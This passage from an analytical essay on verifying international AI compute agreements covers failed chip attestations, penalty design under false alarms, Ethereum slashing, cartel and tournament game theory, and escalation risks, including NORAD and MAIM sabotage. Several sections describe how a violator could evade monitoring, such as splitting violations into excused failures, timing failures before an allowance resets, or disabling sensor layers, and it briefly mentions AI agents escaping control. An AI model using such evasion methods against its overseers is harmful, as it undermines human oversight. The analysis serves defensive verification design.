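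A pause is also limited because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it gives assurance only about declared clusters. If the failed server were a sign of a secret project in another building, switching off the declared chips would not interrupt that project.

### Grace periods, reduced capacity and spare layers

A grace period lets the chips keep running for a fixed time after a failure. Most dropped connections and expired certificates could be repaired within a day, at almost no cost to the operator. To be safe, the period must be shorter than the time the suspect chips would need to complete a serious violation. A 24-hour period would barely be short enough for 10,000 H100s, and even three hours would be too long for 100,000.

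Inspectors could shorten the wait. The draft suggests that every declared facility should be within 12 hours of an international airport, and an inspector already in the building could check a failed server within the hour. Scher and colleagues also let the head of the technical body make certain urgent rule changes alone, such as lowering the training limit, but these lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Pauses could expire in the same way, perhaps after 72 hours, unless the verifier produces new evidence to extend them.

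Reduced capacity would keep useful services running while making a forbidden training run impractical. During large-scale training, groups of chips constantly exchange gradients for the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one full set of gradients is 140 gigabytes, while an answer of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with one another, but their connection to the outside is only fast enough for text.

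If a proof failed, the verifier could impose this limit on the suspect cluster instead of switching it off. The hospital's doctors would still get their answers, perhaps more slowly, but a large training run would become very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The equipment would have to be in place before the failure, because rewiring a data centre during a dispute would take too long.

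The limit has two weaknesses. New methods of distributed training need less communication, so a connection that is too slow for training today may be fast enough later. The limit also does not prevent harm from running an existing model. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. As models improve, that judgement and the assumption that answering questions is harmless both become less reliable.

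Spare layers of verification would let chips keep running when one check fails, because another could take over. If attestation fails, power sensors or network taps might still show that a cluster is doing only its declared work. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not yet ready. A team that counts the chips and watches them on camera doesn't need a working certificate chain. Similarly, browsers could retire broken certificate logs without assigning blame because they had spare receipts from other logs.

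Suppose a data centre has three layers, each down on 1% of days for innocent and unrelated reasons. If the chips must stop whenever any layer is down, they will stop on about 11 days a year. If they must stop only when at least two are down, they will lose about two and a half hours a year on average. A violator would have to deceive or disable two layers instead of one to keep running unobserved.

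The benefit depends on the layers being independent. A power cut could disable the sensors and the network taps together, and an operator could cause one deliberately. Until the technical layers can resist a determined state, an on-site inspector is probably the most practical backup.

### Ethereum's automatic penalties

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has penalised failures automatically since 2020. Its validators are computers that vote on which blocks of transactions belong in the shared record. Each validator's owner deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency, as security, and the validator must sign a vote every 6.4 minutes. The penalty depends only on what the record shows, because the network can't determine why a vote is missing or why two votes conflict.

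The penalty for absence is mild. A validator that misses a vote loses about three-quarters of what it would have earned by voting correctly, so it can break even if it works a little under half of the time. The penalty becomes harsher when validators holding more than a third of the deposits are absent, because the network then can't make new blocks final. If this lasts, the penalties for absent validators grow with every missed vote. The total loss grows roughly with the square of the time absent, so a validator loses about nine times as much in three days as in one.

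The network treats contradictory signatures more severely. A validator that signs two conflicting votes loses a small part of its deposit at once, and the network expels it. About 18 days later, it pays a further penalty that depends on how many others did the same:

further penalty = deposit × 3 × share of all deposits penalised for contradictory signatures

The share covers roughly the 18 days before the offence and the 18 days after it, and the penalty can't exceed the deposit. These are approximate losses under the rules in force since May 2025, if validators have deposited 36 million ether in total:

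| What happened | Loss from a deposit of 32 ether |
|---|---|
| Absent for three days while the network works normally | 0.005 |
| Absent for three days while more than a third of deposits are absent | 0.4 |
| Contradictory votes by one validator alone | 0.06 |
| Contradictory votes by validators with 1% of deposits | 1.0 |
| Contradictory votes by validators with 10% of deposits | 9.7 |
| Contradictory votes by validators with a third of deposits | 32 |

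To make the network finalise two conflicting histories, an attacker would need contradictory votes from validators holding at least a third of the deposits. A single validator that contradicts itself can do little damage and has probably made a mistake, so it loses little of its deposit. When validators holding a third of the deposits contradict themselves together, an attack is a real possibility, so they lose their entire deposits.

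In one of the better-known cases, the network penalised 11 validators in April 2023 because of an operator error. RockLogic, which ran them for the staking service Lido, had the same signing keys active on two clusters of machines, and the two copies signed conflicting votes. Under the rules of the time, each validator immediately lost 1 ether. The further penalty was zero because 11 validators were a negligible share of more than half a million. RockLogic could explain the mistake to its customers, but doing so could not change the penalty.

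A worse accident happened on Holesky, a test version of the network whose currency has no value. In February 2025, three widely used programs contained the same wrong setting for an upgrade, and most validators voted for an invalid block. These validators could not easily return to the correct chain without contradicting their earlier votes. Developers asked operators to switch off the safeguard against contradictory votes so that enough validators could return, and Holesky took about two weeks to recover. On the main network, the penalty for correlated failure could have cost honest owners most or all of their deposits.

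### Would a penalty for correlated failure suit AI chips?

Ethereum's harsher penalties rest on clearer evidence than a failed attestation. Two contradictory signatures prove that someone used the key twice, even if by mistake. The closest equivalents in AI oversight would be two different hashes for the same day's training log, or signed replies that place one chip in two distant countries at once. A failed or missing attestation is more like an absent vote, which Ethereum treats mildly. A similar response would suit failed attestations well. The operator could lose the use of the chip until it passes attestation, but face no other penalty.

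Ethereum's penalty for correlated failure would work poorly for AI chips. Ethereum validator operators can choose among several independently written programs, and the penalty gives them a reason to avoid the most popular one. The operator of an NVIDIA chip has to use NVIDIA's firmware, and the agreement would specify which versions it may run. If a faulty update made 100,000 chips fail at once, their operators would face the heaviest penalty even though they had followed the agreement. Charging the manufacturer would make more sense, because it could have prevented the fault by testing the update or releasing it in stages.

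An agreement still has to consider correlated failures, because a large secret training run needs many chips. It could count only failures that unrelated operators with the same firmware do not share. Failures from a bad update would then be excluded, but 5,000 failures at a single company would all count. Even then, they should lead to an urgent investigation and perhaps a pause, since the company may have made an innocent mistake in its own settings. Ethereum's 18-day delay before the further penalty is also worth copying, because it leaves time to count how many others failed.

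The comparison would be harder if each side made its own chips. China has a growing chip industry, and a bug in Chinese firmware might affect only data centres in China. An American verifier could mistake the bug for a violation ordered by the state. The verifier would need to obtain its own test machines, with the same chips and firmware, before anything failed.

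## Does leniency towards unclear failures invite cheating?

If the only penalty for a failed attestation is losing the use of one chip, a dishonest operator may decide that breaking the rule is worth the failures. Game theorists have studied similar problems for decades, mostly using cartels and computer tournaments as examples. Their results suggest that a verifier can safely forgive a failure when it has evidence of an innocent cause, but that forgiveness based on trust alone invites cheating.

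### The smallest penalty that deters

Suppose a prover decides once whether to cheat. Cheating gains it g, and an alarm costs it L, whatever the cause. With a detection rate of d and a false alarm rate of f, its expected results are:

- if it cheats: g − dL
- if it complies: −fL

Complying is at least as good as cheating if

(d − f) × L ≥ g

The smallest penalty that deters is therefore g / (d − f). Honest provers also pay it when they have a false alarm, so on average each of them loses at least

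f × g / (d − f)

If cheating gains 1 and the check detects 90% of violations, the costs are:

| False alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Average loss of an honest prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, a penalty large enough to deter cheating takes little from an honest prover on average. At 50%, an honest prover loses more on average than a cheat would gain, and it would be better off leaving the agreement unless membership is worth at least 1.25 times that gain. At 90%, no penalty would deter cheating, because honest and dishonest provers would set off alarms equally often.

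The condition also shows which kinds of leniency are safe. Suppose the penalty is 1.18 and the verifier forgives a quarter of all alarms at random. Cheating then adds only 0.75 to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain. The verifier could restore deterrence by raising the penalty by a third, but honest provers would then lose 0.06 on average, as before.

A retry works better because it separates false alarms from violations. If it clears half of the false alarms but no violations, the false alarm rate falls to 2.5%. The smallest penalty that deters cheating falls slightly, to 1.14, and the honest prover's loss halves to 0.03.

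For a given gain, the honest prover's average loss depends only on the ratio of the detection rate d to the false alarm rate f. In the plutonium plant example, the loosest threshold had a 20% false alarm rate and a 56% detection rate. Deterrence would require a penalty of almost three times the gain, and an honest plant would lose more than half the gain on average. The strictest threshold had a 1% false alarm rate and a 9% detection rate. An honest plant would lose only about an eighth of the gain on average, but the penalty would have to be about 12 times the gain. Few parties to an AI agreement could impose a penalty that large for a secret training run, and an honest prover who triggered a false alarm would bear all of it.

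### Why a cartel punishes when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price could mean a member has secretly overproduced, or only that demand was weak.

The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to their ordinary, more competitive output for a fixed time, then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more at first but makes such a price war more likely. Firms keep to the agreement if they expect this added risk to cost them at least as much as they would gain by overproducing.

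In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work that out, so when the price falls they all know weak demand was the cause. They start the price war anyway, because if they skipped it out of trust in one another, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would have a reason to do it.

Innocent firms pay a substantial price for this. If F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in an honest week, and each price war lasts n weeks, the share of time the cartel spends in price wars is

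nF / (1 + nF)

In an example by Green and Porter, F is 2.5% and n is 10. The cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them, even though nobody cheats. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s.

A government could make the mistake that the cartel avoids by reasoning that its rival would not risk a severe penalty, so a failed proof must be a fault. The conclusion may well be true, but if the government always reasoned this way, its rival would no longer face a penalty. Forgiving a failure because a test found a repaired memory channel is much safer, since a cheat can't count on the test finding one. Green and Porter's firms can't investigate a low price, but an AI verifier can usually investigate a failed proof, so it can avoid punishing many of the innocent.

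The cartel also can't single out a suspect, so a price war punishes every member. A failed attestation identifies a machine and its operator, so the penalty can fall on that operator alone. But if two states' only sanction is to suspend the agreement, both bear the penalty, as cartel members do in a price war.

Porter found that the most profitable cartel of this kind restricts output less than a monopolist would. It gives up some profit in normal times to reduce the temptation to cheat, so its price wars can be rarer or shorter. An AI agreement could similarly set a slightly looser limit on training, if that reduced what a party could gain by breaking it. In the one-period condition, halving the gain halves both the penalty and the honest prover's loss.

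*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that some of the best arrangements in this model use only two levels of output. That suggests an agreement doesn't need many grades of penalty just to deter cheating. A better reason for a graduated response is that the early steps produce evidence.

### Generosity and contrition

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simpler model of the same problem. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game around 1980, and a strategy called "tit for tat" won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

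Tit for tat copes badly with errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error breaks the pattern. With rare random errors, both players cooperate in only a quarter of rounds in the long run, and they average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

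Permanent retaliation is riskier still. A strategy that never cooperated again after one defection came 52nd of 62 entries in the second tournament, even without noise. Axelrod (2000) points out in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that a single mistaken belief about the other player is enough to trigger such retaliation.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies for noise, where players sometimes make a move they did not intend. It uses tournaments, theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which successful strategies become more common from one generation to the next. *TourExec-Doc* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a program for such experiments that runs all 63 strategies from the second tournament with an adjustable amount of noise.

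The first remedy is generosity, which means letting some defections pass. Wu and Axelrod found it highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. The second is contrition, in which a player that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. This did even better when the other players had adapted to noise, because it quickly restored cooperation. The third, Pavlov, switches its move after a poor result, and it was not robust.

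Generosity has a limit, and the limit follows from the same reasoning as the deterrence condition. A player that defects once against a generous opponent gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the opponent retaliates in the next round, the player loses 3 (0 instead of 3). If the opponent forgives a share p of defections, a single defection doesn't pay as long as

3 × (1 − p) ≥ 2

The opponent can therefore forgive at most a third of defections, the same rate that the formula in Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives for these payoffs. A noisy check lowers this limit. With a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is about 22%, because a defection raises the chance of an alarm by only 85 percentage points.

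A rerun of the second tournament is a reason not to overrate generosity. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the original code and gave each move a 1% chance of being flipped. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, while tit for tat cooperated 70% of the time and did worse. However, many entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had expected noise. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) found that tit for tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the measure of success, so the rankings are only a rough guide for a treaty.

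### When the accused knows it did nothing wrong

Another limitation of the tournaments, and a more important one for compliance proofs, is that their noise changes a player's actual move, which both players then see, whereas a false alarm changes only what the verifier sees.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) showed in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that contrition fails when a player misperceives the other's move. A contrite player keeps track of which side is in good standing, and a player that defects without provocation loses its good standing. After an accidental defection, both players agree on who was at fault, and cooperation resumes after one round of retaliation. But if one player wrongly believes that the other defected, the accused regards the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, which starts a cycle like the ones between tit-for-tat players.

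Contrition would therefore suit an operator whose engineer left a chip in debugging mode, since the operator could admit it and accept a small penalty. An operator whose chip failed because of a missing reference file has nothing to admit. An agreement could avoid the feud by basing penalties on the official record of failures, regardless of fault. Both sides would then agree on the operator's standing even if they disagreed about the cause. An honest operator would probably accept this if a failure meant losing one chip for a few days, but not if it meant confessing to a violation.

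Arms races involve both kinds of error. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation under several sources of uncertainty, including the four in this table. The AI examples and the responses are suggestions.

| Source of uncertainty | Example in AI oversight | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | An operator blames a bug for a deliberate violation | Forgive only if the preserved logs support the claim |
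| Imperfect intelligence | A missing reference file makes a compliant chip fail | Fix the check and cancel the alarm |
| Problems of interpretation | Both sides see the same mismatch but disagree on its meaning | Agree in advance on what each result means |
| Problems of control | An employee loads unapproved firmware against orders | Accept an admission and a small penalty |

Downs and Rocke (1990) examined in more depth tacit bargaining, where a state uses actions instead of words to reach an outcome that requires the other side's voluntary cooperation. After a failed proof, for example, an operator might disconnect the suspect machines without being asked, and the verifier might respond by postponing a penalty. But the verifier has to interpret this with the same imperfect information. A government that saw a rival's chips go offline during a dispute could mistake the concession for an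 attempt to hide something, so the operator would do well to announce it first.

### Many small failures

If a verifier judged each failure separately and forgave it, a prover could split a large violation into many small ones, each with a plausible excuse. Suppose a secret project is worth 1 to the violator and takes ten steps, each of which causes one unexplained failure. The partial penalty described earlier, here 0.1 per failure, would remove the profit, but an honest operator that averages five innocent failures a year would lose 0.5 a year.

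A penalty based on the accumulated record burdens the honest operator much less. Suppose an operator faces no penalty for its first ten failures in a year, but a single large one if it has more. If innocent failures are independent, an honest operator exceeds ten in about 1.4% of years. The violator, with its ten extra failures, exceeds the limit in 99.3% of years. A penalty of 1.02 is enough to deter the whole project, and the honest operator loses 0.014 a year on average.

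That penalty would not deter a smaller project. Three steps would gain the violator 0.3 but raise the chance of a penalty by only 12 percentage points. The penalty would have to be about 5.5 to make even a single step unprofitable. The honest operator would then lose 0.08 a year, which is still less than a sixth of what it would pay in separate fines.

The allowance also has a loophole, because operators know their own count. An operator with two failures by late December could add eight deliberate ones before the count resets in January. A moving twelve-month window would make this riskier, since the eight would still count alongside the next year's innocent failures. Fining each failure separately avoids the loophole, because every additional failure costs the same. An agreement could combine the two approaches by requiring a short investigation of every failure and reserving the heavy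 penalty for operators with many failures.

Otto Borufsen's entry in Axelrod's second tournament worked in a similar way. It behaved much like tit for tat but had ways to escape from a series of retaliations. Every 25 moves, it checked how often its opponent had cooperated, and it started defecting if the opponent seemed random or mostly uncooperative. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament without noise, it came second to tit for tat. When they added noise, it came tenth, but ahead of tit for tat.

 

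A public record can support cooperation even between parties that rarely deal with each other. Axelrod describes a model by Nowak and Sigmund in which players can see how often others have cooperated, and each player sets its own threshold of tolerance. Under certain conditions, cooperation survived though two players might meet only once.

### Where the models fit badly

All these results assume that a cheater can still be punished later. According to a theorem that Axelrod cites, tit for tat can sustain cooperation only if the next round matters enough compared with the present one, which means more than two-thirds as much with the tournament's payoffs. A state that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military advantage might not fear retaliation. The next round would then count for almost nothing, and no later penalty would deter the state, however reliable the check. The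 parties would have to prevent such a violation, so a verifier might pause a large cluster on evidence too weak to justify a penalty.

The models also assume that the players are equals. A fine that deters a small cloud company may be a minor expense for a large one, and a state that makes its own chips would lose less if cut off from foreign ones. One partial remedy is a bond, which a party deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats. Axelrod, discussing work by Raub and Weesie, notes that a bond reduces the temptation to cheat, limits the other side's loss and reveals something about the party that offers it. The parties could scale bonds to each operator's size, but a government is unlikely to deposit enough to offset a decisive military advantage.

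The false alarm rate is the hardest number to agree on, because nobody has measured it for an AI agreement. Suppose the parties assume 5% and set the penalty at 1.18, but the true rate is 50%. An honest prover would lose 0.59 on average, ten times as much as the parties intended. Cheating would also add only 0.47 to the expected penalty, which is less than the prover would gain from it.

An operator can also influence its failure rate. If unexplained failures carry no penalty, it has little reason to replace worn chips or test its updates. A dishonest operator might keep unreliable chips in service so that a few deliberate failures would not stand out. The verifier could limit this by basing each operator's allowance on the failure rates of other operators with similar hardware, rather than on its own past rate.

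## How can pressure to act fast turn a fault into a confrontation?

A government that can't rely on later penalties has to stop a violation before it is complete. But diagnosing a failed proof can take days or weeks. If leaders believe a rival's secret project could succeed sooner than that, they have to decide what to do before they know whether the project exists.

Suppose that 5,000 chips in a Chinese data centre fail attestation on the same night because of a bug in Chinese firmware. Events could then go like this:

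1. American analysts can't find the cause. They calculate that 5,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in a little over two days.
2. The president doesn't want to attack but orders a military cyber unit to prepare to disable the cluster, in case there is no time later.
3. Chinese intelligence notices the preparations. China's leaders know they have broken no rule, so they conclude that the United States wants an excuse to attack. They disconnect the data centre from outside networks to protect it.
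4. The American monitoring equipment loses its connection, and the analysts report that China is hiding something.

By the fourth step each government has real evidence of hostile behaviour, although nothing has happened except a bug and two precautions.

The American analysts have also made a mistake by judging the disconnection as if it had happened in calm times, forgetting that their own side had ended the calm. If they treat it like the refusal in the earlier example, which 80% of violators but only 10% of honest operators would choose, it raises the probability of guilt from 16% to about 60%. But an honest operator that expects a cyberattack has a good reason to disconnect. If 60% of honest operators would do so, the probability rises only to about 20%.

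The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

### How long a violation takes

The time actually available to respond depends on the violation. In 2024, Meta published a log covering 54 days of Llama 3 training, and DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took just under two months on 2,048 chips. Companies have since acquired much larger clusters, but they tend to use them to train larger models, not to finish sooner.

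A violator that wanted only a mid-sized model could train one much faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the chip speed they assume, 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about six days, and 100,000 in 14 hours.

An alarm can come at any point during a run. If every point is equally likely, the chance that the run finishes before the diagnosis is

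q = time needed for diagnosis / length of the run

or 100% if the diagnosis takes longer than the run. The table assumes a diagnosis in five days, the time that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state to explain itself.

| Suspected violation | Time it takes | Cost of waiting five days |
|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model | About two months | Low: a 9% chance that the run finishes |
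| Training a model like gpt-oss-120B on 10,000 H100s | Six days | High: an 86% chance that it finishes |
| Moving chips to a secret site | Weeks or months before many are running | Low, though the chips get harder to find |
| Using AI to speed up AI research | Months or a few years | Low at the start, high near the end |
| Copying a model's weights to another country | Minutes or hours | None, because the copy has already gone |

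The last row is easy to check. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. No government could diagnose an alarm or respond to it in that time, so skipping the diagnosis would not stop the transfer. Acting before the diagnosis helps only when the violation will finish before investigators have an answer but after a response could take effect.

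The row about AI research is the hardest to judge. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research, they might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Five days is a small part of that time. But a rival can't tell from outside how far along such a project is, and a fearful government will assume it is almost finished.

The estimates also depend on how long the diagnosis takes. Engineers at ByteDance often needed weeks to trace a fault to the hardware. If the investigation lasts three weeks, the chance that a two-month run finishes first rises from 9% to 39%.

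### When a leader would rather not wait

A simple calculation shows when the fear of waiting becomes strong enough to justify an attack. Let p be the probability that a violation is under way, H the harm if it succeeds, and C the cost of attacking an innocent data centre, including any retaliation. An immediate attack has an expected cost from mistakes of (1 − p) × C. Waiting has an expected cost of p × q × H. Waiting is therefore better if

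q < (1 − p) × C / (p × H)

With p at 16%, the results are:

| Harm compared with a mistaken attack | Waiting is better if q is below | Two-month run | Six-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Any value | Wait | Wait |
| 20 times as large | 26% | Wait | Attack |
| 100 times as large | 5% | Attack | Attack |

This model generously assumes that an attack would work, that the diagnosis will be conclusive, and that the leader knows all the figures. Even so, the choice depends heavily on H, the figure people disagree about most. A leader who thinks a rival's superintelligence would end human life could justify an attack at almost any probability of guilt, and no improvement in the proofs would do much to change that.

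A less drastic way to stop the chips could change this. If the two sides have already agreed on a precautionary pause, a worried leader can ask for one instead of choosing between attacking and doing nothing. The accused side also has less reason to fear the request, because it knows what will happen next.

### Eleven weeks to clear up a tremor

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor, of about magnitude 3.5, near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Less than a year earlier, Russia had signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

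American intelligence was already suspicious, because satellite images had shown activity at the test site that summer. Within days, officials were treating the tremor as a probable nuclear test, and the administration asked Russia for an explanation. Russia replied that the tremor had been an earthquake. On August 28 the *Washington Times* published the accusation.

University seismologists could examine many of the same recordings as the government, and they soon disagreed with it. The tremor came from under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site, and a weaker one followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. The waves also did not match a bomb's. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces mainly pressure waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces strong sideways waves as well. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim, seismologists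 at Columbia University, argued in *Nature* that October that the signal looked like an earthquake's.

The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. In early November, eleven weeks after the tremor, the agency announced that the event had not been nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. It still would not say for certain that the event had been an earthquake.

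The analysts had correctly observed activity at the test site and a tremor nearby, but they were wrong to connect the two. An AI verifier could easily make the same mistake if a data centre received new equipment in the same week that its attestations failed.

The government was wrong for eleven weeks, but the error did little damage because nobody had to act on it. The test ban was not in force, so the accusation triggered no sanction, and a single small test would not have changed the military balance. The leak still made it harder to back down quietly, and by November the affair had become part of the American debate over ratifying the treaty. Outsiders could correct the mistake because the data was open. The logs of an AI data centre would be secret, so an agreement would have to give some independent group access to them.

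### Six minutes at NORAD

Early on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon, at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces, and at a reserve command post. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

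Senior officers held an emergency conference. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real launch, and none had detected anything. After about six minutes, they concluded that the warning was false.

The apparent attack was simulated data from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system and spread to the other command posts. It took much longer than six minutes to explain exactly how this happened, and officials later admitted they could not reproduce the failure. The Air Force moved such tests to a separate building.

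The officers had needed to know only whether missiles were in the air, not the cause, and they could find out from sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer. Four command posts had shown the same attack because all four had received the same data, so their agreement only looked like confirmation.

An AI verifier could work in the same order. In the first hours, it would try to find out whether the suspect cluster was doing anything dangerous, by checking its power use and network traffic or sending an inspector already in the building. The search for the fault could then take weeks. The first check is harder than it was at NORAD, because radar can show that the sky is empty, while power use can rule out dangerous activity only if the cluster's chips were idle.

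Moscow learned of the incident from the press, and within a week the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. He had reason to worry, because American aircraft had taken off and missile crews had gone on alert. If Soviet commanders had raised their own readiness in response, American sensors would have detected the first real activity that appeared to support the false warning.

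NORAD had another false warning on June 3, 1980. Engineers left the system as it was to see whether the error would recur, and it did on June 6. They traced it to a failed computer chip worth 46 cents. If they had replaced parts or restarted everything on June 3, they might never have found the chip.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will disable a rival's AI project rather than wait for it to produce a superintelligence that could be used against them. They think this threat could keep the peace, because states have little reason to bid for dominance if they know that rivals will wreck the attempt. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

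The attacks could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, with missile strikes as a last resort.

In nuclear deterrence, satellites can detect a missile launch, but under this scheme no comparably distinct event marks the moment when an AI project becomes a threat. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in his 2025 essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state that cannot see its rival's progress clearly may miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project.

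Failed compliance proofs add to the uncertainty, because covert sabotage is meant to look like a fault. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, made centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. By several accounts, the Iranians blamed poor parts and their own staff until security researchers exposed the worm in 2010. An AI company whose model trained badly would have similar trouble telling sabotage from a fault. Meta had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day during the logged part of Llama 3's training, and sabotage would be easy to hide among so many.

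An ordinary defect could also be mistaken for sabotage and provoke retaliation. If states are known to sabotage one another's training runs, an engineer who finds a chip giving wrong answers has to consider that a foreign agency caused it. And if sabotage altered a chip's firmware, the attacked state's next attestation would fail, so that state would appear to be breaking the agreement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* answers part of this. It recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate and that they accept inspections, so that a rival can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. It also recommends building large data centres away from cities to limit deaths from a strike. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the scheme against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a project large enough to matter would be hard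 to hide from foreign intelligence.

That is probably right about whether a large project exists, but it helps less when both sides already know about the cluster and disagree about what it has been computing since last night. Inspections could help there, but they would rely partly on attestations and re-runs, which sometimes fail for innocent reasons. The scheme therefore depends on the same evidence whose failures cause the problem. If false alarms led to sabotage often enough, a state would also gain little by keeping to the rules, since it would be sabotaged anyway.

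*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack. Deterrence would then rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government with an alarm that might be false and no milder response available would have to choose between an act of war and doing nothing.

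Scher and colleagues also keep disrupting a superintelligence project as an option, but only after inspections and sanctions. A fault is less likely to lead to sabotage if other steps have to come first.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk to each other when something goes wrong with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Both governments confirmed a channel at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week.

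Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Each announces a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Neither passage defines an incident. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which might matter more if a dispute over a data centre came close to an attack.

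Few details have emerged since the announcement. In an interview published a week later, on October 3, Bessent still spoke of a notification process that he planned to propose. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), the September talks had covered AI agents that escape control and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. Both governments face these dangers, and each can report one without admitting that it broke a promise.

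On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each side could use the channel to promptly warn the other of a serious failure in one of its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But Bessent gave no starting date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). The Chinese account of Trump and Xi's November 19 meeting in Shenzhen reported Xi's call for more communication on AI safety risks but did not mention the channel (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

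When a compliance proof fails, the verifier sees the problem first, and the prover may not know that anything is wrong. A channel for reporting only one's own incidents would therefore fit poorly. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar gap in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side thus had to report its doubts about what it was seeing as well as its own accidents. A verifier could use the AI channel in the same way, to tell the other side which check failed, what it is doing about the failure, and which precautions should not be mistaken for an attack.

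Contacting the other side also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. An agreement could name technical staff on both sides who speak every week about routine failures. They would be easier to reach in a crisis than ministers, and would already know which servers tend to fail.

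Checking that a rival has kept its promises about emergencies is harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not today verify an agreement on detecting and responding to computational emergencies. They answer "maybe" to whether states could do so after five years of serious effort, compared with "yes" for rules about what data centres compute. For some years, then, calming an incident will depend more on people talking than on proofs.

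### Automatic responses

If there isn't enough time to think, one solution is to decide on a response beforehand and have a machine carry it out. A rule that disabled a cluster within seconds of a failed proof would stop almost any training run before it finished. But it would also leave people no time to find an error, as the officers at NORAD did in six minutes.

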